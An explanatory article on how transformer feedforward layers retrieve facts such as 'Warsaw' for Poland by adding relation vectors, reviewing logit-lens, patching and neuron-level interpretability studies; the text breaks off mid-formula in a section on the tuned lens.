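# How feedforward layers in language models answer factual queries by adding vectors

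## How a language model's layers add up to a prediction

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one piece at a time, and many of its predictions require a fact. For example, the prompt "The capital of Poland is" calls for "Warsaw", which isn't in the prompt. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, traced such a completion through GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. Late in the network, the model's internal state matches "Poland" better than any other word. Then a component called a feedforward layer adds a vector to that state, and the best match becomes "Warsaw". Adding the same vector to a state that matches "China" tends to move "Beijing" up the model's ranking of possible next words, so the vector behaves more like the relation "capital of" than like a fact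 about Poland.

A relation vector raises the score of the related answer when it is added to a state that represents a subject. Adding one is a simple way to answer a question about geography, but a feedforward layer's design doesn't require this method. The layer computes a nonlinear function of the state, so it could return an unrelated vector for every country.

### The residual stream

GPT-2 and nearly all later language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Models differ in how they split text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The transformer then replaces each token with a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers in GPT-2 Medium, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

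Each layer computes an output and adds it to the vector at a token position rather than overwriting that vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another only through what they add to it. What a layer adds stays in the stream until another layer adds its negative.

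Every layer has two parts, attention and a feedforward layer. (Papers also call the feedforward layer an FFN or an MLP, for multilayer perceptron.) In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the state at one position after layer l is

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the output of attention and m(l) the output of the feedforward layer. Applying the rule from the bottom of the network to its last layer L gives

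x(L) = x(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L)

In GPT-2 Medium, this sum has 49 terms, one for the original token vector and two for each of the 24 layers. The model is still not linear, because every a(l) and m(l) depends on the state that its layer receives, so changing an early term also changes the later ones.

Attention and feedforward layers differ in which positions in the text they can use. An attention layer has several heads working in parallel, which move information between positions. Each head reads the residual stream at only the current and earlier positions, and adds a transformed version of what it reads to the stream at the current position. A feedforward layer processes each position separately, using only the residual stream at that position.

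The model predicts the next word at the last token of the prompt, here "is", which the literature calls the final position. A feedforward layer at that position has no direct access to the token "Poland", so it can map Poland to Warsaw only if attention has already moved information about Poland to that position. The architecture also allows a feedforward layer to produce "Warsaw" at the position of "Poland", with attention moving the answer to the final position later. Only experiments can show which route a given model uses for a given fact.

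The input to the feedforward layer differs slightly between models. In GPT-2, it is the state after attention has added its output. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that recurs in this literature, attention and the feedforward layer both take x(l−1) as input. The sum has the same form in both models.

### From a vector to a word

To turn the final state into a prediction, the model uses a matrix called the unembedding, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2). The model scores each token by multiplying its unembedding vector and the final state entry by entry and adding up the products. This dot product is the token's logit. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

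Suppose vectors had three entries instead of 1,024. Let the state be (3, 0, 1) and let the unembedding vector of "Poland" be (2, 0, 1). The logit of "Poland" is then 3×2 + 0×0 + 1×1 = 7. If the unembedding vector of "Warsaw" is (1, 2, 0), its logit is 3. With only these two tokens in the vocabulary, softmax would give "Poland" a probability of 98%.

Now let a feedforward layer add m = (−1, 3, 0). The state becomes (2, 3, 1), and the arithmetic goes the other way:

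| Token | Logit before | Score of m alone | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| Warsaw | 3 | 5 | 8 |

"Warsaw" now has a probability of 95%. The middle column shows the dot product of m with each unembedding vector, which is exactly the change in each token's score. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write this property as E(x + o) = Ex + Eo, where E is the unembedding, o is the output of a feedforward layer and x is the state it is added to. Any internal vector therefore has a score for every token, whether or not it is a finished state, and the full set of scores is that vector's image in vocabulary space.

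The toy example leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the state just before the unembedding. It subtracts the average of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Some newer models, including Llama 2, skip the subtraction (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). One can fold the learned constants into the unembedding, which leaves only a division by one number that is the same for every token. For example, halving the last state above changes the logits to 2.5 and 4, so "Warsaw" still leads but its probability falls to 82%.

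Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, treat normalisation as a scaling factor and otherwise ignore it. However, the divisor depends on the whole state, so a given vector changes the logits less when it is added to a large state than to a small one. Contributions measured on different prompts are therefore not strictly on the same scale.

### Reading the state before the last layer

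Since the state at every layer is a vector of the same length, one can apply the unembedding at any layer, not only the last. This method, the logit lens, which some papers call early decoding, gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write it as LayerNorm[h]·W, where h is the state at that layer and W is the unembedding, and note that it amounts to setting the additions of all later layers to zero. Merullo and colleagues compare it to putting print statements in a program.

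Merullo and colleagues base their claim about Poland on such readings. The prompt gave France and Paris as a worked example and then asked for the capital of Poland. The top token was "Poland" after layer 18 and "Warsaw" after layer 19. From many such readings, they distinguish three stages. In argument formation, the subject is the top token. In function application, the answer replaces it. In saturation, the top token stops changing.

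The lens can mislead because the middle layers of a network need not use the same coordinates as the last. Belrose and colleagues found that for BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers. On GPT-Neo, the lens systematically favoured some words until the very end of the network. They propose a tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, but they also judge that the simple version works reasonably well on GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues did their closest work on GPT-2 Medium, but they also took readings from BLOOM, which deserve more caution.

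*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, refines the logit lens. It introduces a Jacobian lens, which replaces the later layers with their average linear effect on the model's output at the current position and all following ones. Applied to Claude models, this lens recovers meaningful words from layers where the logit lens gives noise. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment, reports a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B and notes that the new lens does only mildly better than the logit lens when it counts effects on a single token. A question about capitals concerns only the next token, so using the logit lens is less of a handicap here, at least in the later layers.

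Direct logit attribution applies the same operation as the logit lens, but to one term of the sum (the output of a single attention head or feedforward layer) instead of the whole state. In the example above, the feedforward layer's direct attribution is 5 for "Warsaw" and −2 for "Poland". Neither figure means much alone, because adding the same constant to every logit does not change the softmax output. Researchers therefore look at differences, here 7 in favour of "Warsaw", or subtract the average over the vocabulary first.

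Direct attributions leave out a component's effects through later layers. An attention head that copies "Poland" to the final position may add nothing to the logit of "Warsaw" itself, so its direct attribution would be zero, even though the feedforward layer depends on the subject the head supplies.

### Facts and interventions

Experiments on factual recall usually write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (Poland, capital of, Warsaw) or (Beats Music, owned by, Apple). The prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to produce the attribute. Experiments often score only the attribute's first token. Geva and colleagues (2023), for example, count "Wash" as the answer when the full name is "Washington".

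A logit lens can show "Warsaw" appearing at some layer, but not whether its appearance there affects the output. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and the output may depend on information that never shows up as a top token. Lincroft and colleagues describe this as the difference between what a model represents and what it uses. Finding out what it uses requires changing something and running the model again.

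Patching replaces an internal vector with one from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure in which a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal vectors. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites one vector, such as the output of one feedforward layer, with its saved counterpart. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that vector carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Repeating this over layers and positions shows where that information is located.

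Copying a vector from a run that gives the right answer into a run that gives a wrong one tests whether the vector is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the original vector was necessary. The two tests can disagree when either of two components can produce the right answer alone. Replacing the vector from just one of them leaves the answer unchanged, so testing each component separately for necessity will miss both.

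Merullo and colleagues used patching to test whether a feedforward output is enough by itself to promote a capital city. They took the output from the question about Poland and inserted it into a string of unrelated words that repeated "China" and never mentioned capitals. Any boost "Beijing" then received could not have come from an instruction in the prompt.

Patching detects only what differs between two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of": a patch between these will find components that handle the person but miss any that only establish that the answer is a country. Similarly, a patch between questions about the capitals of Poland and China would not detect a layer that adds a constant relation vector for "capital of", because the layer's output is the same in both runs. Finding it requires varying the relation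 or moving the vector into a prompt that lacks the relation.

Ablation removes a component's output vector, most simply by replacing it with zeros. The 2023 paper by Geva and colleagues does this to feedforward and attention outputs, ten consecutive layers at a time. If the answer gets worse, the component contributed to it in some way. But zero is an arbitrary value, and the later layers may receive a state unlike any that occurs in ordinary use. An alternative is to substitute the component's average output over many prompts. The two methods should give different results for a relation vector, because zeros delete it, while an average over capital-city questions would leave it nearly intact.

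Ablating a component may do little harm even when the component matters, because in some models other components partly compensate for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost contribution, so the ablation showed less than a third of the component's true effect.

### Analogy offsets

The idea of a vector that stands for a relation is older than the transformer. Word2vec, a method from 2013, assigns each word one fixed vector whatever sentence it occurs in. An analogy offset is the difference between two such vectors, for instance v(Paris) − v(France), and one uses it to complete an analogy by adding it to a third:

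v(Paris) − v(France) + v(Poland) ≈ v(Warsaw)

Ferrando and colleagues credit the observation to Mikolov and colleagues, and researchers have since tested it on many kinds of word analogy. The addition has the same form as the step inside GPT-2 Medium, where adding a vector to a state that matches "Poland" gives a state that matches "Warsaw". But an experimenter gets the offset by subtracting one word's vector from another's in a finished table, whereas the feedforward layer computes its vector each time from a state that already contains whatever the earlier layers have added.

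## What feedforward layers write, read as words

The output of a feedforward layer is itself a sum, and its terms are far simpler than the layer as a whole. Each feedforward layer of GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 units called neurons. Neuron i has an input vector k_i and an output vector v_i, both as long as the residual stream and both constant once training ends. When a state x arrives, the neuron computes a single number, its activation:

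m_i = f(k_i · x)

The layer then adds up the output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation:

FFN(x) = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + … = Σ m_i v_i

Here x is the state after layer normalisation. Most papers leave out the constant bias terms. The function f is the layer's only nonlinear step. Some models use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, while GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother function that lets small negative values through. The input controls how much of each v_i the layer adds, but it can't give any v_i a new direction.

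Since the unembedding is linear, the split carries over to the logits. For a token w with unembedding vector e_w, the layer's output changes the score by

e_w · FFN(x) = Σ m_i (e_w · v_i)

Geva et al. (2022) call e_w · v_i the static score, because it is the same for every input, and m_i the dynamic coefficient. The static scores depend only on the weights, so one can list the tokens that any neuron promotes without running the model.

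In the toy example with "Poland" and "Warsaw", the feedforward layer added (−1, 3, 0). Two neurons could produce that output:

| Neuron | m | v | Static score, Poland | Static score, Warsaw | Change, Poland | Change, Warsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | (−1, 1, 0) | −2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Sum | | (−1, 3, 0) | | | −2 | 5 |

Neuron A alone multiplies the odds of "Warsaw" against "Poland" by e⁴, or about 55. Neuron B raises "Warsaw" a little and lowers "Poland".

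This algebra holds for any network of this shape, including one with random weights, so only experiments can show whether the separate terms mean anything. Researchers first examined this question closely in small models between 2020 and 2022.

### What activates a neuron

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) gave this view of the layer its standard name. A key-value memory compares a query with a list of keys and returns the values stored with the keys that match. In a feedforward layer, the state is the query, the input vectors are the keys and the output vectors are the values. The only formal difference is that a neural key-value memory applies softmax to its match scores, so that the weights add up to one, while a feedforward layer does not.

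To find out what the keys match, they sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, 160 in all. For each neuron, they computed the activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training set ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

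Every neuron had at least one identifiable pattern, with 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the prefixes. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, often just a shared last word. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to prefixes that ended in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, most patterns were semantic. One neuron in layer 16 responded to text about television shows, whatever the wording. Deleting the last token of a prefix also lowered the activation less in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

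One neuron in layer 10 is of special interest for factual recall because it responded to a relation rather than to any particular entity. The prefixes that activated it most included ones about a woman in a competing team, a man in the Indian delegation and *Toy Story* on a list of fifty films. The students labelled the pattern a "part of" relation.

Three prefixes in 25 is a low threshold, though, and the 25 strongest matches in a corpus of over 100 million tokens show little about what a neuron does at ordinary levels of activation. Being able to describe what activates a neuron is also weak evidence that training put a concept there. In a later study, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe the texts that activate a neuron and then predict, from the description, where else the neuron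 would be active. Neurons in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B scored 0.71 out of 1, while neurons with random weights scored 0.68. On Llama-3.1-8B the gap was wider, 0.75 against 0.66.

### What a neuron promotes

In the 2020 paper, Geva and colleagues also tested whether a neuron's output vector predicts the word that follows the text that activates it. They multiplied each output vector by the unembedding matrix and checked whether the highest-scoring token was the next word in the training example that activated the neuron most strongly. In layers 1 to 10, the tokens almost never matched. From layer 11, the match rate rose, reaching 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess from the vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens.

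The match is far above chance, but even at its best it fails for more than 96% of neurons. The matches are also more often set phrases than facts. For a neuron in layer 15 with "part" as its top token, "part" was the next word in 92% of the 50 examples that activated it most strongly, such as "owing in large part". The near-zero agreement in the lower layers may mean that those neurons do something other than predict the next word, or it may be an effect of the method, which is as unreliable as the logit lens far from the last layer.

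In 2022, Geva and colleagues examined whether the tokens that a neuron promotes belong together, even if they don't complete its trigger. They sampled ten output vectors per layer from the same Wikipedia model and from the 12-layer version of GPT-2. Annotators read the top 30 tokens of each vector and marked any pattern that at least four tokens shared. One GPT-2 neuron promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers". Another promoted "which", "whose", "whom" and "where".

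The annotators tied 55.1% of the top tokens in the Wikipedia model to some concept, and 37% in GPT-2. For random vectors with the same mean and spread, the figures were 22.7% and 16%. Geva and colleagues think these numbers are underestimates, because annotators had to judge rare words and word fragments without context and needed 8.5 minutes per vector. The patterns appeared at every depth, unlike the agreement with next words.

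They also intervened on the model, which is stronger evidence than the annotation. They picked ten GPT-2 neurons with top tokens such as "safe" and "thank", and held their activations at 3 while the model completed 1,225 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. The share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. In this case, the neurons affected the output as expected from their static scores. The choice of neurons mattered a great deal, since the share fell only to 52.7% with ten neurons that an automatic toxicity filter had rated harmless.

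### From single neurons to the whole layer

A typical input to the Wikipedia model activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, so the layer's output is a sum of many vectors and looks unlike any one of them. In the 2020 paper, Geva and colleagues ran 4,000 prefixes through the model and compared the top token of each layer's total output with the top token of every neuron in that layer. The layer's top token matched no neuron's top token in at least 68% of cases. When there was a match, the token was often a common word such as "the" or "of", which suggests that single neurons produce very frequent continuations and that most other predictions come from many neurons combined.

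A layer's total output is also harder to interpret than the individual vectors added to produce it. Excluding patterns of function words and punctuation, annotators in the 2022 study could explain only 19.7% of the top tokens for whole-layer outputs in the Wikipedia model and 11.8% in GPT-2, no better than for random vectors.

This can be consistent with the account of Poland and Warsaw, because the effect of a layer's output depends on the state it is added to. Suppose the state gives "Poland" a score of 10, "Warsaw" 8 and "Beijing" 2, and the layer adds 0 to "Poland", 4 to "Warsaw" and 6 to "Beijing". "Warsaw" then has the highest score, 12, although the layer's own top token is "Beijing". Geva and colleagues found that when a feedforward layer changed the top token of the residual stream, the new token was usually a compromise that neither the earlier state nor the layer's output had ranked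 first.

### Promotion and elimination

"Warsaw" can overtake "Poland" because its own score rises or because the score of "Poland" falls. To see which is more common in general, Geva and colleagues ran 2,000 Wikipedia sentences through the 24-layer GPT-2 and the older Wikipedia model. They collected events in which a feedforward layer lifted the model's eventual answer to first place, where it stayed, and events in which a layer pushed the leading token down the ranking. For each event, they took the ten neurons with the largest contributions (activation times length of the output vector) and recorded the scores those neurons gave the promoted or demoted token.

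In GPT-2, a token rising to first place got an average score of 1.3 from these ten neurons, and the highest score was 8.5. A token moving down got an average of 0.1, with extremes of 4.0 and −3.6 that nearly cancel out. They concluded that feedforward layers work mainly by promoting tokens, and that the leading token drops because the layer pushes others past it. The last two layers of GPT-2 are an exception because they give the leading token strong negative scores.

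The analysis has a weakness: it covers only ten neurons, which by the paper's measure typically make up about 5% of the total contribution in a layer. If each of the other 4,000 or so neurons lowered the leading token's logit by just 0.001, together they would lower it by 4, and the analysis would miss it. The results do show that the strongest neurons favour the winner and don't single out the loser.

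### Gated layers in newer models

Most models since about 2023 have a different feedforward layer. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) lists Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen3 and Gemma-2 among them. In these gated layers a neuron has two input vectors, and its activation is a product:

m_i = f(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

The output is still Σ m_i v_i, so it can still be read in vocabulary space. Papers such as *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) continue to start from this reading.

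But the second factor can be a large negative number, whereas GELU in GPT-2 allows only small negative activations. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that the same neuron can therefore add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. Interpreting such a neuron requires looking at both ends of its token ranking. They compared the input and output vectors of all neurons in 12 gated models. In the early and middle layers, neurons tend to write a direction similar to one they detect. In the last layers, they tend to reduce the direction they detect. Earlier work on GPT-2 had found neurons that reduce what they detect mostly in the early layers, so the 2022 result on promotion may not carry over to newer models. This remains open because Gerstner and Schütze analyzed only the weights and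 ran no ablations.

Single neurons in newer models appear to show clear patterns less often than the 2020 paper suggested. In a study by Ye and colleagues, one of the researchers inspected 50 neurons from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and found no clear pattern in 36 of them. The usual remedy for unreadable neurons is a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a longer list of features. Here the results were almost the same, with 35 of 50 features unclear. The standard was stricter than in 2020, because a pattern had to be clear across a neuron's top texts rather than recur in just three of them.

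Neurons are hard to read partly because each usually has several meanings at once. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split the weight vectors of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into components that each act strongly on a small set of tokens. To test a component, they placed the neuron's output vector in a prompt that makes the model describe the vector in words, then counted the component's tokens in the description. Removing the component made those tokens 87% to 90% rarer, while removing a different component of the same neuron made them somewhat more common. Neuron weights in gated models can therefore still be read as words, but at a finer level than the whole neuron. Because a neuron has several meanings, it also promotes all of its concepts whenever it is active, and other neurons have to cancel those irrelevant to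 the prompt.

*MemoryLLM* (2026) argues that keys are hard to interpret. A key responds to a state that earlier layers have already mixed with context, so the same word can activate different neurons in different sentences, and finding what triggers a neuron requires a laborious search through training text. Factual prompts avoid part of this problem because an experimenter can keep the wording constant and change only the subject.

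### The same output for every country, or a different one

If every prompt asks for a country's capital, the states at the final position share a part r, which reflects the question, and differ in a part c, which depends on the country. In an ungated layer, a neuron with input vector k has activation f(k · r + k · c). When f is ReLU, a neuron with k · r = 2 and k · c = 0 for every country always has activation 2. If k · r is instead −1, and k · c is 4 for Poland and 0 for all other countries, the activation is 3 for Poland and 0 for the others. A gated neuron can use one input vector to match the question and another to match the country, then multiply the results.

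The difference between the layer's outputs for two countries is

FFN(x_Poland) − FFN(x_China) = Σ (m_i(Poland) − m_i(China)) v_i

Every neuron with equal activations in the two prompts contributes nothing to this sum. If nearly all the active neurons have about the same activation in both, the layer adds nearly the same vector for Poland as for China. It then raises the score of "Warsaw" by about the same amount in both prompts, and likewise for "Beijing", so the choice between them must come from the state the layer adds its vector to. If neurons whose activations differ between the prompts dominate, the layer can supply the answer itself.

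*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) describes an idealised case of such a specific output. Earlier steps bring "Michael" and "Jordan" together at one position, a neuron responds to the pair, and its output vector adds "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls". In real models the association is probably spread over many neurons, since networks represent more features than they have neurons. Beckmann notes that this changes little, because a direction spanning many neurons still has a definite output.

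Different neurons can produce nearly the same layer output in different prompts. One neuron might respond only to Poland and another only to China, yet both could have output vectors that promote capital cities in general. The layer would then add nearly the same vector in both prompts, but from separately stored entries. Merullo and colleagues moved an output from one prompt to another, which tests only the sum of the neurons' contributions. Finding out whether the same neurons produced that sum each time requires measuring their individual activations.

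## Argument formation, function application and saturation

The logit-lens readings of GPT-2 Medium on Poland come from a paper that Merullo and colleagues posted in 2023 and presented at NAACL, a language-processing conference, in June 2024. The prompt was "Q: What is the capital of France? A: Paris" followed by "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The France example shows that only a city name should follow "A:", but it contains nothing about Poland.

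The terms "argument formation" and "function application" treat the relation as a function, get_capital(x), with the country as x. The model's 24 layers are numbered 0 to 23. With Somalia and Mogadishu as the example, the lens gave nonsense for layers 0 to 11. At layer 14 the top token was the fragment "St". "Poland" was the top token from layer 15 to layer 18, and "Warsaw" from layer 19 to the end. With France as the example, a reading taken inside layer 19, after attention but before the feedforward layer, still gave "Poland", so the feedforward layer changed the top token from "Poland" to "Warsaw".

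A list of top tokens makes the switch look more sudden than it is. Merullo and colleagues also plotted the difference between the logits of "Warsaw" and "Poland", and it grew gradually. Suppose "Poland" leads by 5 after layer 16 and each later layer shifts the difference by 2 toward "Warsaw". "Poland" then leads by 3 after layer 17 and by 1 after layer 18, and "Warsaw" leads by 1 after layer 19. Only layer 19 changes the top token, although all three layers shift the difference by the same amount.

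### The X-shaped plot

To combine many prompts in one plot, Merullo and colleagues used the reciprocal rank, which is 1 for a token in first place, 0.5 in second and 0.1 in tenth. They averaged it at each layer, separately for the subject and the answer. The subject's curve rises and then falls, and the answer's curve rises past it, so the two lines form an X.

The plots include only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the arm of the X that tracks the answer has to end in first place. The subject's rise is more informative because the selection doesn't require it. The scale also exaggerates changes near the top. A move from second place to first adds 0.5, while a climb from 1,000th to tenth adds only 0.099. When the answer takes first place from the subject, the subject's value drops from 1 to 0.5 even if its own score hasn't changed.

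The X appeared in three tasks. In the first, the model had to name the capitals of 248 countries and territories. The second used 200 prompts that list coloured objects, and the model had to name the colour of one of them. The answer in the worked example, "Silver", is capitalised, so the model has to turn the "brown" in the prompt into "Brown". Here "brown" is the argument and capitalisation is the function. In the third, the model had to give the past tense of 1,567 verbs, with prompts such as "Today I abolish. Yesterday I", to which the answer is "abolished".

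The models ranged from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, through the three larger versions of GPT-2 and GPT-J, to BLOOM, with 176 billion. Most showed the X, and it was clearer in those with more layers. Merullo and colleagues suspect that this is partly an effect of measurement. They took readings only after each feedforward layer, so if attention brings in the subject and the feedforward layer replaces it within the same layer, the subject doesn't appear in the readings. This would be more likely in models with fewer layers, because each layer has more to do.

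They place function application about two thirds of the way through the network. For Poland it happens later, at layer 19, which is the twentieth of 24 layers, or 83% of the depth.

### Only one-to-one relations?

Naming capital cities, capitalizing words and forming past tenses are all close to one-to-one relations, in which each subject has one answer and different subjects have different answers. Merullo and colleagues tried six more tasks on GPT-2 Medium to see whether this matters. In a many-to-one relation, several subjects share an answer, and in a many-to-many relation, a subject can also have several answers.

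| Task | Example | Type | One-shot accuracy | Subject rises first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite with "un-" | able, unable | One-to-one | 12.0% | Yes |
| Third person of a verb | become, becomes | One-to-one | 22.4% | Yes |
| Plural of a noun | album, albums | One-to-one | 51.6% | Mostly no |
| Kind of animal | anaconda, snake | Many-to-many | 30.4% | No |
| Official language | Argentina, Spanish | Many-to-many | 71.2% | No |
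| Nationality of a person | Balzac, French | Many-to-one | 73.2% | No |

They conclude that the mechanism applies only to one-to-one relations. Low accuracy doesn't explain why the pattern is missing on some tasks, because GPT-2 Medium did best on nationalities and languages, where the subject never rose, and worst on the two tasks where it did.

But the model answers only about one in eight "un-" questions correctly, so an average over correct answers would be based on few prompts, and an average over all answers would mostly reflect failures.

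Noun plurals are also a problem for the conclusion. They are as one-to-one as verb forms, yet Merullo and colleagues call their result for plurals mostly negative and think the model uses this kind of processing only some of the time. So a one-to-one relation is not enough, even if it turns out to be necessary.

With three tasks on each side, other differences could also explain the split. In both of the additional tasks where the pattern appeared, the answer contains the subject. The unembedding vectors of "become" and "becomes" may be so similar that "become" ranks highly while the state is moving towards "becomes", though the same should then happen with "album" and "albums". In the tasks where the pattern did not appear, the tokeniser may split a name such as "Balzac" into fragments, so the lens would have no single token to show.

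The best comparison in the set is between capitals and official languages, because both have countries as subjects. The subject rises in one and not in the other. But the two relations also differ in how predictable the answer is without knowing the country. About twenty countries have Spanish as an official language, so a model can give "Spanish" a high score before it has made much use of the particular country, while no city is as likely an answer for capitals.

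*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024), a direct follow-up, provides a possible counterexample. It reports the same mechanisms in GPT-2 Small for products and their developers, such as "iPhone" and "Apple", with the developer's name emerging at layer 8 (the last layer is 11). This relation is many-to-one because companies develop many products. The paper's 14 pairs name each company only once, but the model learned the relation from training text, where companies appear with more than one product.

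The evidence for the six additional tasks comes only from the lens. Merullo and colleagues tested capitals by moving a feedforward output into another prompt, but they report no such test for these tasks. A feedforward layer could add a fixed vector for "official language of" to a state in which "Argentina" ranks only fifth, and the plot would show no X. The lens readings therefore don't establish the claim in their introduction that language models do not use the mechanism for such relations.

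### Without a worked example

Merullo and colleagues also asked GPT-2 Medium for the capital of Poland with no example before the question. The model then answers in a full sentence, "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", so the first token it writes is "The". The readings were:

| Layers | Top token |
|---|---|
| 0 | ( |
| 1–8 | A |
| 9–17 | The |
| 18–22 | Poland |
| 23 | The |

"The" is already the top-ranked token at layer 9. "Poland" replaces it for five layers, and "The" returns to the top at the last layer. Merullo and colleagues interpret this as argument formation occurring even though the model is more likely to produce a full sentence. "Warsaw" never ranks first, so argument formation can occur without function application.

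Alternatively, the state may carry "Poland" because it is the fourth word of the sentence the model is about to write, or because attention copies the most distinctive word of a question to the final position whatever the question asks. In either case, a subject in first place would not by itself show that the network is about to look something up.

Lv and colleagues made a larger study of prompts without examples. They combined 15 wordings, such as "As we all know, the capital of X is", with 15 countries, and they recorded the probabilities of the country and the capital instead of their ranks. The first two stages appeared again:

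| Model | Number of layers | Layer of the switch | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 10 | 92% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 15 | 67% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 27 | 78% |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 22 | 72% |

The choice of layer depends partly on the definition. In GPT-2 Large, the capital becomes slightly more probable than the country at layer 22, but the two stay close until the country's probability drops sharply at layer 27, which is the layer Lv and colleagues count. In Llama-2-7B, the feedforward layer already promotes the capital at layer 19, where the country first becomes prominent. "Two thirds" is therefore a rough average over a range from about 60% to 90%.

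OPT-1.3B was an exception. For the capital of England, the part of the feedforward output that Lv and colleagues credit with function application pointed from "England" towards "not" rather than "London". They explain the rise of "London" as a by-product of the fall of "England", but in the probabilities they report for this prompt, "England" rises and "London" falls.

Lv and colleagues did not find saturation when they measured probability instead of rank. In GPT-2 Small, the probabilities of both the country and the capital drop sharply in the last two layers, though the drop is milder with one or two worked examples. They conclude that the earlier paper found a stable final stage because it used ranks, and a token can stay ranked first while its probability falls.

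They trace the drop in the last layer to two sources. Attention heads add very common tokens, such as "and", and the feedforward layer pushes the state towards a frequency-weighted average of the whole vocabulary. Blocking both effects in GPT-2 Small raised the capital's probability from 5.5% to 25.9%. They suggest that the last layer lowers confidence because training heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. They call the evidence for the feedforward part anecdotal because they could test it only on GPT-2. Whatever the cause, the late layers keep changing the scores after the top token has stopped changing.

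### What the logit lens can miss or distort

The same study shows that the lens can miss an effect. In GPT-2 Small, the capital overtakes the country during the feedforward step of layer 10. Yet when Lv and colleagues applied the unembedding to the feedforward output alone, countries and capitals both had a probability of zero, because other tokens scored far higher. The output still favored the capital slightly over the country, which was enough to reverse their order because the two were nearly level in the residual stream.

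To find that difference, they used regression to split the output into rescaled copies of the layer's inputs and a constant part, the same for every prompt. In the plane containing the unembedding vectors of the country and the capital, the constant part pointed almost exactly from the country to the capital, with a cosine of 0.946 (1 would be perfect alignment). The cosine for the whole output was 0.361. Because a plane has only two dimensions, a random vector would reach 0.946 about one time in ten for any one country. But the constant part was also well aligned in GPT-2 Large, at 0.821, and in Llama-2-7B, at 0.772.

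Belrose and colleagues applied the lens to whole states and measured how far its average prediction differs from the model's own. The gap was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. On the same measure, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits. One cause of the lens's gap is that a few entries of the state vary enormously, and differently from layer to layer.

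The nonsense in layers 0 to 11 therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 Medium has yet to process the question there. The subject could be present at the final position, in other coordinates, well before layer 15. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the steps that lead to the word "worst" became readable six layers earlier with a tuned lens than with the plain lens, which gives an idea of the possible delay. The deep layers were readable with both lenses.

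In BLOOM, the lens often just echoes the input token. At the final position of a question about Poland, however, that token is the colon after "A", not "Poland". Echoing would rank the colon first, so it can't by itself produce the X that Merullo and colleagues found in BLOOM.

The tuned lens can distort the stages in a different way. It computes

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

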